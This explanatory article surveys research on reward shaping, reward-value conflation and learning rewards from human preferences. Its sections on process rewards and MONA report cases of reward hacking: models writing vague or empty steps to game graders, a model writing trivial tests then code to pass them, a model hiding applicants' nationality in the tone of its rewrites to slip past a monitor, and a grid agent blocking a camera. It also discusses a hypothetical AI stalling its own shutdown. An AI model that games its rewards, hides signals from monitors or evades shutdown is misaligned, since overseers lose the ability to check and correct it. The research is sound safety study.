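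Kosoy's experiments meet the same condition, since their average score equals the reward, but Kosoy's agent knows which experiment measures its goal. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it, as when a man pursues holiness in a world without any. There may then be no experiment that could check the signal. The proposal explains why a rational agent would not want to manufacture its own reward signal, but not how an agent would discover that its signal is biased.

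### Bonuses for finding things out

Many shaping rewards encourage exploration. A potential defined on the state of the environment cannot represent these rewards, because they depend on what the agent has already seen. One such reward, a bonus for surprising observations, can keep an agent in front of a television that changes channels at random.

Lidayan and colleagues extend the potential theorem by treating learning as a decision problem. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state includes the agent's whole history as well as its physical situation, and a learning algorithm is a policy. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to visit a nearby bush that has a 10% chance of being better food. The value of its state has two parts: the reward it could expect from its position given only its initial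 beliefs, and the value added by the information it has gained since. Watching the television adds nothing to either part, even if the pictures are surprising.

The extended bonus is $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$, where $\phi$ may be any function of the history $h_t$. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form never change which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form can guarantee this. The telescoping argument still applies, but the proof is more complicated because the history now includes rewards.

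The researchers tested this on a training process that searches for good learning algorithms. Each algorithm had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid 90% of the time and the other 10%. Early in training, the algorithms switched machines too often. A potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid first helped correct this, and training still arrived at the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same number directly as a bonus, training settled on algorithms that stayed with the first machine to pay, even when it was the worse one.

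More commonly, a designer wants a good final policy for one environment and doesn't mind how the agent learned it. Here the theorem also requires that the potential be bounded and never decrease during training. The bonuses in a run still telescope, but they leave behind the potential at the end of the run, which the agent's policy can affect. Because the potential can only rise and has a ceiling, for any small amount there is a time after which it can't rise by more than that amount. From then on, the policy that is best with the bonus is worse than the true best policy by at most that amount.

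In a task with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, the number of different levers tried so far is a potential of this kind. A bonus based on this number encouraged an agent to try more levers, and disappeared as the agent ran out of new ones. A bonus for varied behavior has no such limit, and an agent that received one kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others.

A harder test used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses:

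| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid at every step | The car climbed higher early in training, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting |
| Current distance, used as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but the bonus did not help the car learn |
| Greatest distance so far in training, smoothed and used as a potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

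Rewarding the current distance may have failed because the car loses its bonus when it rolls back, and rolling back is part of the solution. Its record distance stays the same when it rolls back.

### Grading the steps of an argument

A version of the 20-room problem arises when language models reason in writing. A model may write hundreds of lines before it answers, and a reward for a correct answer doesn't indicate which lines helped. A process reward model, usually a neural network, scores each step instead.

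The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against rewarding progress when it trained its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded an initial version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for correct answers and for using a required format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a sparse reward was enough partly because the model already solved about one problem in six at the start, and the training compared 16 attempts at each question with one another.

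DeepSeek gives three reasons for its decision: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. The company adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Prolonged use of learned rewards for whole answers also risked reward hacking, so DeepSeek used them for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that rewarding only the outcome may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can check the answer.

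In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced much of the hacking to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. If a model can write ten vague planning steps that score 0.5 each, or a complete solution in four steps that score 0.9 each, the planning earns 5 in total and the solution earns 3.6. In their experiments, models trained on the sum learned to write high-scoring thinking steps and leave out the solution. Training collapsed at about step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests was around 30, down from 39.5 before training.

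Their remedy is to value a response by its worst step, which in the example favors the solution by 0.9 to 0.5. The same model then reached an average of 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with rewards for correct answers alone. The methods that used process rewards needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. But these scores are for the best version saved during training, and at step 270 the model trained only on process rewards began to hack them too. Models in this state wrote things like "Thank you" or nothing at all, since an empty answer contains no mistake for a process reward model to detect. Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

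Training could collapse even when the model's answers were correct. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses that the answer checker had marked as correct.

Another remedy, suggested by the potential theorem, is to reward each step for the change in score it produces. If the score estimates the chance of eventually solving the problem, a step that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4, and an empty planning step earns nothing. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first. If the model also receives a reward for the correct answer, and the score, which serves as the potential, returns to zero at the end, adding these rewards doesn't change the best policy. Without a reward for the answer, only the last score is left to maximize,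 and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply because there is no true reward whose best policy it could preserve.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested that case by training a small language model on AIME problems using only process reward models. With one of these, Skywork, they scored each response by its last step. With the other, from the Qwen family, they used the lowest score of any step, much as Cheng and colleagues recommend. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. With Skywork the model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, and with Qwen it learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little. A model this small might have solved few AIME problems under any training, so the near-perfect rewards are more telling than the low accuracy.

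Other researchers have had trouble getting any benefit from rewarding steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports dividing reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scoring the steps with another language model, fixed rules or measures of uncertainty. None of these methods worked for any of three model sizes on two sets of problems. Any plausible reward for steps was specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra. This fits DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define and judge.

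*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, warns that every added shaping reward gives a model something new to exploit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for solving problems in varied ways. The bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but a model may still pursue it and neglect the task during training. The researchers therefore cap the bonus and give it only for correct solutions.

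## How a small reward for means can defeat the end

An agent can repeatedly collect a reward for being in a useful state, unlike a potential-based bonus. Even a small reward of this kind can do a lot of harm. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, mixing a few percent of value into the reward is enough to replace the best policy with the worst.

### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy $\pi$ by its average reward per step over an endless run, written $r_\pi$, instead of by a discounted total. The highest achievable average is $r_*$. Without discounting, the total reward from a state usually grows without limit, so they define value relative to the average:

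$$V_*(s)=\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\big(r(S_t)-r_*\big)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big].$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the best policy and $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. If starting in one state instead of another adds a single reward of 5 and changes nothing afterward, the first state's value is 5 higher.

A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are constants $c>0$ and $k$, and a number $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1, such that

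$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*.$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta=1$, the proxy treats value as reward. The constants $c$ and $k$ change only the proxy's unit and zero point, so they don't affect which policy has the highest average. The definition assumes that $r$ and $V_*$ differ by more than a change of unit and zero point, so each proxy has at most one degree of conflation.

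### Three states

The example has a common state with a true reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. The agent has two actions, MOVE and STAY. From the common state, MOVE reaches the intermediate state with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the intermediate state, MOVE always leads to the goal. In both of these states, STAY leaves the agent where it is. From the goal, either action returns the agent to the common state.

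Suppose $M=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The right policy is to always MOVE. The agent then spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal, so it earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

An agent at the goal earns 20 and returns to the common state one step later. The average reward per step is 0.186, so the goal's value is about 19.8 higher than the common state's. An agent in the intermediate state loses 1 and reaches the goal one step later, so the intermediate state's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's. The intermediate state therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly as high a value as the goal.

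Setting the proxy to zero in the common state, a degree of conflation $\beta$ gives

$$\hat r(\text{intermediate})\approx-1+19.63\,\beta,\qquad \hat r(\text{goal})\approx20-0.19\,\beta.$$

An agent that always moves reaches the goal only once in 102 steps, so its average proxy reward is about 0.2. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects that state's proxy reward on every step. With $\beta=0.05$, this is −0.02 and the agent does better by moving on. With $\beta=0.07$, it is 0.37 and the agent stays. Marklund and colleagues derive the exact condition for staying:

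$$\hat r(\text{intermediate})>\frac{\hat r(\text{common})+\epsilon\,\hat r(\text{goal})}{1+\epsilon},$$

as long as the intermediate state's proxy reward is also higher than the common state's. Here the agent switches at a degree just above 0.061, and its true average drops from 0.186 to −1 all at once.

The same condition gives the switching point for other versions of the example:

| Reward at the goal | Chance per step of leaving the common state | True average of the right policy | Degree of conflation above which the agent stays |
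|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.33 | None |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.166 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.79 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

If the agent can always leave the common state immediately, even a proxy reward that consists entirely of value doesn't trap it. But when the goal is very valuable and very hard to get back to, a proxy that is only 0.2% value is enough to trap the agent.

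### Theorem 1 and the triangle

Theorem 1 applies to any fixed degree of conflation $\beta_*>0$, however small. If the proxy conflates reward and value to at least that degree for all $M$ and $\epsilon$, then for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has a true average of −1, the lowest possible.

The proof uses $\epsilon<\beta_*/3$ and $M>9/\beta_*^2$. These bounds are sufficient but far from necessary. For a degree of 0.07, the bound on $M$ requires a goal worth more than about 1,800, but a goal worth 20 was enough in the worked example.

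Marklund and colleagues also explain the result with a picture. We can describe any policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state. All conceivable combinations of shares form a triangle, and each corner represents an agent that spends all its time in one state. The goal's corner is at the top, the common state's is at the lower left and the intermediate state's is at the lower right.

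The agent can achieve only a sliver along the bottom of this triangle. It can spend all its time in either of the lower corners, but it can't spend much time at the goal. Under the right policy, the agent spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, which puts the policy just above the lower left corner.

Average reward is a weighted sum of the three shares, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the picture, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver farthest in that direction. Because the true reward is so high at the goal, its direction is almost straight up, and the farthest corner is the right policy. But the upper edge of the sliver, which runs from the right policy to the intermediate state, is almost flat, so the line perpendicular to it also points almost straight up. The best corner changes when the reward's direction crosses that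 perpendicular. The intermediate state's value is nearly equal to the goal's, so adding some value to the reward tilts its direction to the right. A slight tilt is enough to cross the perpendicular and make the lower right corner the best policy for the proxy.

### What makes an environment fragile

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that they expect to cause the same trouble elsewhere:

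- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

If the agent could not stay in the intermediate state, conflation would do no harm in the example, since the agent would have to move on to the goal. If the intermediate state's true reward were close to the average, the agent might still get stuck there, but it would lose little.

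The first realistic illustration is an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists often use exposure therapy, in which they expose the patient to a thought that triggers the compulsion and ask the patient to resist the compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose developers train the AI on a reward learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. The learned reward will probably be high when a patient resists for a minute, because that is a step toward recovery. But once patients are cured, they stop coming, and the AI gets no more reward from treating them. The AI may therefore get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

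A responsible company would notice and correct this. Marklund and colleagues reply that the therapist might then get stuck on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction, so they prefer a method that prevents the problem in general.

Their other illustration is an AI that avoids being shut down. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, since survival is a means to that goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead." Conflation could produce the same behavior even if people's goal is for the AI to shut down. Steps toward shutdown have a high value to them, so a conflated proxy gives the AI some reward for taking those steps. Shutdown ends these rewards, so the AI may get the most reward by preparing for shutdown indefinitely.

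Both illustrations are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues have proved the theorem only for the three-state example. They leave to future work a general theorem for environments with the two properties. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The figure of 0.061 is therefore hard to apply to a real system, where $\beta$ may not exist. But the trap doesn't require an exact mixture. The condition for staying applies to any proxy in the example, and a proxy that is correct everywhere except for a reward of 1 in the intermediate state also satisfies it.

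### Looking one step ahead

The three-state agent gets stuck because it plans over a long future, in which it can collect the intermediate state's reward again and again. Suppose instead that it looks only one step ahead and receives the full value of the next state, so that $\beta=1$. In the intermediate state, STAY leads to a state worth 18.6 and MOVE leads to one worth 19.8, so it moves. In the common state, STAY earns 0 and MOVE has an expected reward of 0.19, so it also moves. The agent follows the right policy even though its reward consists entirely of value.

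With the same reward and an endless horizon, the agent would stay in the intermediate state and collect 18.6 on every step, because always moving would average only 0.38. A state's value already includes all the reward the agent expects later. An agent that adds up the values of many states therefore counts the same future reward many times, while an agent that looks one step ahead counts it once.

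An agent that looks just two steps ahead never reaches the goal. If it moves on at once, it receives 19.8 for the goal and then 0 for the common state. If it stays for one step and then moves, it receives 18.6 and then 19.8. It therefore stays, planning to leave on the next step, but then it faces the same choice and stays again.

The one-step agent depends on accurate values. The goal is worth only about 1.2 more than the intermediate state, so a designer who overestimated the intermediate state by 7% would also leave this agent stuck.

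### Replacing foresight with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents with a short horizon for a related reason. It addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later one earn a reward it doesn't deserve. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behavior and changing the reward, but this fails if the strategy is too subtle for people to detect.

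Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The agent chooses the action with the highest immediate total,

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for this step and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Approval is thus a reward for means. The agent can pursue distant goals, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance.

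Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval is the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the one-step agent follows a best policy, as it does in the three-state example. If approval is instead the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it looks for the best next action instead of copying the expert's.

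A MONA agent provably has no incentive to control states and rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. But a MONA agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's approval, for example by making a harmful action look useful.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. On each task, both kinds of agent received the same rewards, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

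In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. Its training did not reward it for writing tests that made the next step easy.

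In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's loan as small compared with her income, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had an extremely low disposable income. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

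The monitor may not have taught the ordinary model to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes into the hole. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that was long enough for this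 but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a series of auctions, and expected MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary training, the agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Approval must come before the outcome

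Basing approval on the observed results of the agent's actions would be easier, but reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the approval for the rewritten text. Despite the one-step horizon, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy would respond to nationality.

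They describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. They recommend something near the safe end, in which the overseer predicts how much the action will help the agent complete the task, without seeing what happens next.

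Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this range with approval learned from data. In the original published results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with exact approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple models, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and the other whether it would lead to hacking. Approval was the difference between their predictions.

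The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one training run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, as Heath points out, so we don't yet know whether learned approval stops a competent agent from hacking the reward.

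### The price of a short horizon

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect one-step tricks more easily than longer ones, and advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If the agent is very capable, one small step might still do serious damage.

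The agent also gives up good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and in January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They thought it would be most useful where people can't reliably judge outcomes and can't tolerate even rare failures that look like successes.

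A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent safer or weaker. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where a one-step agent gets a reward of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91, because the path that is better over two steps is worse over three. A one-step agent could also take the first half of a reward hack by chance, because that half happens to be rewarded immediately. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such strategies.

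### Limiting the agent in other ways

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a very capable agent with an imperfect reward will cause a disaster. They do not extend Theorem 1 to more environments. Instead they consider any reward for outcomes that a designer fixes in advance, whatever its faults, and calculate how much information about people's preferences it must contain to be safe:

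$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average result. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent optimizes the best reward function a designer could choose without knowing what people want in this case. The last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coin tosses, and it grows as the results of optimizing without this knowledge approach zero.

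Suppose the acceptable result is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make billions of choices. For a program that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

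The main reason to doubt such figures is that the theorem assumes the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that people dislike one kind of blackout gives no information about whether they dislike any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but real preferences are probably related across outcomes in more complex ways.

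Under their assumptions, random behavior is safe and only a competent agent causes a disaster. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Their proof limits optimization by penalizing the agent for moving away from a harmless starting policy, which resembles a common technique for training language models. Farquhar and colleagues had already objected to relying on that technique, because a policy's distance from its starting point doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

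Both limits make the agent less useful, so Marklund and colleagues suggest letting it keep learning what people want while it works. It could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer could correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does. They have not yet worked out when this would be enough to prevent a disaster.

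## How human beliefs enter a learned reward

A designer who cannot write down a reward function can train a neural network, called a reward model, to learn one from people's choices. Usually, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one. The reward model learns to assign rewards that would explain many such choices, and the agent then trains on those rewards. If people pick a clip partly because of what they expect to happen next, the reward model can assign high rewards to promising positions as well as to good results.

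Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used this method to train agents on video games. Each clip covered 25 of the agent's steps, about 1.7 seconds of play, and the longest training schedule used 6,800 comparisons. Reward models of this kind give each clip a score, and predict that a person will choose clip $h$ over clip $h'$ with probability

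$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\big(\text{score}(h)-\text{score}(h')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

### Three ways to score a clip

What the reward model learns depends on what the designer assumes people are comparing. Researchers have proposed three scores for a clip that passes through states $s_0,\dots,s_T$:

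| Model | Score | What the person compares |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ | The reward earned within the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\big]$ | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | The reward earned within the clip, plus what the person expects afterward |

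$Q_*(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The advantage is therefore 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse action. In the last row, $V$ is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong.

The method Ibarz and colleagues used assumes that people compare clips by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives an example where this assumption seems implausible. An agent loses 1 point on every step until it reaches its goal, and each of two clips shows it taking two steps. In one clip it follows the best route. In the other, its moves leave it 4 points worse off than the best route would. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will be equally likely to choose either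 one. The cumulative advantage model scores the clips 0 and −4, and predicts that 98% of people will choose the better route. Knox and colleagues also report that in their earlier work, people's choices fit cumulative advantage better than partial return.

The scores are closely related. If every action has a certain result and the person's values are correct, the advantages telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V_*(s_T)-V_*(s_0).$$

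Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return then predict the same choice between any two clips that start in the same state. Bootstrapped return and partial return predict the same choice between clips that end in the same state, because the final values cancel.

### A treasure and an imaginary shortcut

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues for bootstrapped return with the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. The person judging the robot may believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, when there is actually a wall.

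Suppose the robot is on square 2 of a row of eight, with the treasure on square 8. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to square 1. Clip B shows it taking two steps right, to square 4. The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, so A is better by partial return even though it moves the robot away from the treasure.

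A person with the right map values square 1 at 3 and square 4 at 6, which gives bootstrapped returns of 2 for A and 4 for B. A person who believes in the shortcut thinks the treasure is one step from square 1 and values that square at 9, which raises the return for A to 8 and leaves B at 4. Both people want the robot to find the treasure quickly, but the first chooses clip B and the second chooses clip A.

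Now suppose that the person who believes in the shortcut compares single steps from square 2, and that the robot knows the real map. A step left scores $-1+9=8$ and a step right scores $-1+7=6$, so the person picks the step left 88% of the time. The robot's conclusion depends on which model it uses:

- If it assumes partial return, it can explain the choice only by a difference in reward, so it concludes that reaching square 1 pays 2 more than reaching square 3. It may then stay at the left wall to collect that reward repeatedly.
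- If it assumes cumulative advantage, it concludes that going left is the best move. It knows there is no way through the wall and assumes the person knows this too, so it infers that there must be a large reward at the left end.
- If it assumes bootstrapped return, it can learn the person's reward and the person's expectations separately. For example, it can compare a one-step clip from square 2 to square 1 with a two-step clip from square 3 to square 1. The person prefers the shorter clip by exactly 1, whatever square 1 is worth to them, which reveals the cost of a step. The robot can then discard the person's values, plan with the reward on the real map, and go right.

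The third robot succeeds only because the person really does judge by bootstrapped return. If the person instead compares cumulative advantages calculated on the wrong map, moving left from square 1 has an advantage of 0, since it seems to lead straight to the treasure. All three methods then reward the robot for pushing against the wall. Marklund and Van Roy summarize whether each method recovers an acceptable reward function from unlimited data:

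| How the person chooses | Robot assumes partial return | Robot assumes cumulative advantage | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row comes from an example with a good state and a bad state. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving to the bad state gives 0, and every action in the bad state gives −1. A person who looks only at the reward within a one-step clip prefers moving to staying. A robot that interprets this preference as a judgment about the best action will leave the good state and then average a reward of −0.5 or lower per step.

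### A reward model that learns the value function

Marklund and colleagues proved how completely a reward model can mistake value for reward. In their Theorem 2, people judge by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and rewards depend only on the state. Each comparison shows two single moves from the same state $s_0$, one to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The person picks the first with probability

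$$\sigma\big(r(s_0)+V(s_1)-r(s_0)-V(s_1')\big)=\sigma\big(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\big).$$

The reward of the starting state cancels because both clips contain it. For its part, the learner predicts a probability of $\sigma(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1'))$. With unlimited data, the two probabilities become equal, so the difference in learned reward between the two states equals the difference in value. If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, then

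$$\hat r(s)=V(s)+\text{constant}$$

for every state $s$. The learned reward is simply the person's value function.

Checking how well the reward model predicts these choices would not reveal the mistake. The model predicts them perfectly, because the wrong assumption fits data on single moves from a shared state as well as the right one does. In the three-state example, if the chance of leaving the common state is small, the mistake makes an agent trained on the learned reward stay in the intermediate state whenever the goal is worth slightly more than 1.

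Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. The mixture can also depend on which clips people see. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of two actions in the same state, with rewards of 0 and 0.5. If clips of the first action usually end in a state worth 1, and clips of the second in a state worth −1, their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5. People will usually choose the first, and a learner that assumes partial return may assign it the higher reward, even if everyone's values are correct.

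### How people train a dog

People's feedback seemed different from a reward long before these theorems. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, people could give anything from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers recorded on a scale from −1 to 1.

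The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path toward the house, turns off into the garden, and returns to where it started. The loop earned 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. A dog maximizing its reward could therefore have walked in circles instead of entering the house. Most people did think that dogs consider the future, as 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

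Ho and colleagues suggest that this happens because people use rewards to communicate. Someone who praises the dog is telling it that its last move was correct, and expects it to understand this. Of the 39 people, 17 mostly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. That pattern resembles an advantage, which compares an action with the alternatives. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which comes closer to rewarding a useful position. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward maximizer.

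In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves improved on a fixed schedule until it followed the path perfectly, and on the last day it walked the loop. People had given less praise as the dog improved, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was 0.67. A later article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, contrasts the same two accounts of teaching.

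The experiments are evidence against treating human feedback as plain reward, but they do not show which model fits choices between clips, because the participants rated single moves in a very small world and never compared clips.

### The agent on the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning to compare clips, and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The contractors nevertheless preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior instead of exploring.

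The researchers also trained agents on artificial choices calculated from each game's score. Human choices led to clearly worse play than these in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They led to better play only in Beamrider, probably because the contractors' preferences happened to provide helpful shaping. The difference in Montezuma's Revenge arose partly because the contractors penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not, and because the game is very sensitive to labeling errors.

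Marklund and colleagues use two agents from this study as examples of conflation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent has to jump up to a window to catch a suspect, but it walked back and forth below the window. Both agents collected learned reward without scoring in the game. Montezuma's Revenge closely resembles the three-state example, since an agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely but can complete the level only once. The Private Eye agent also sometimes jumped and missed, as if the reward model rewarded nearly catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a separate fault.

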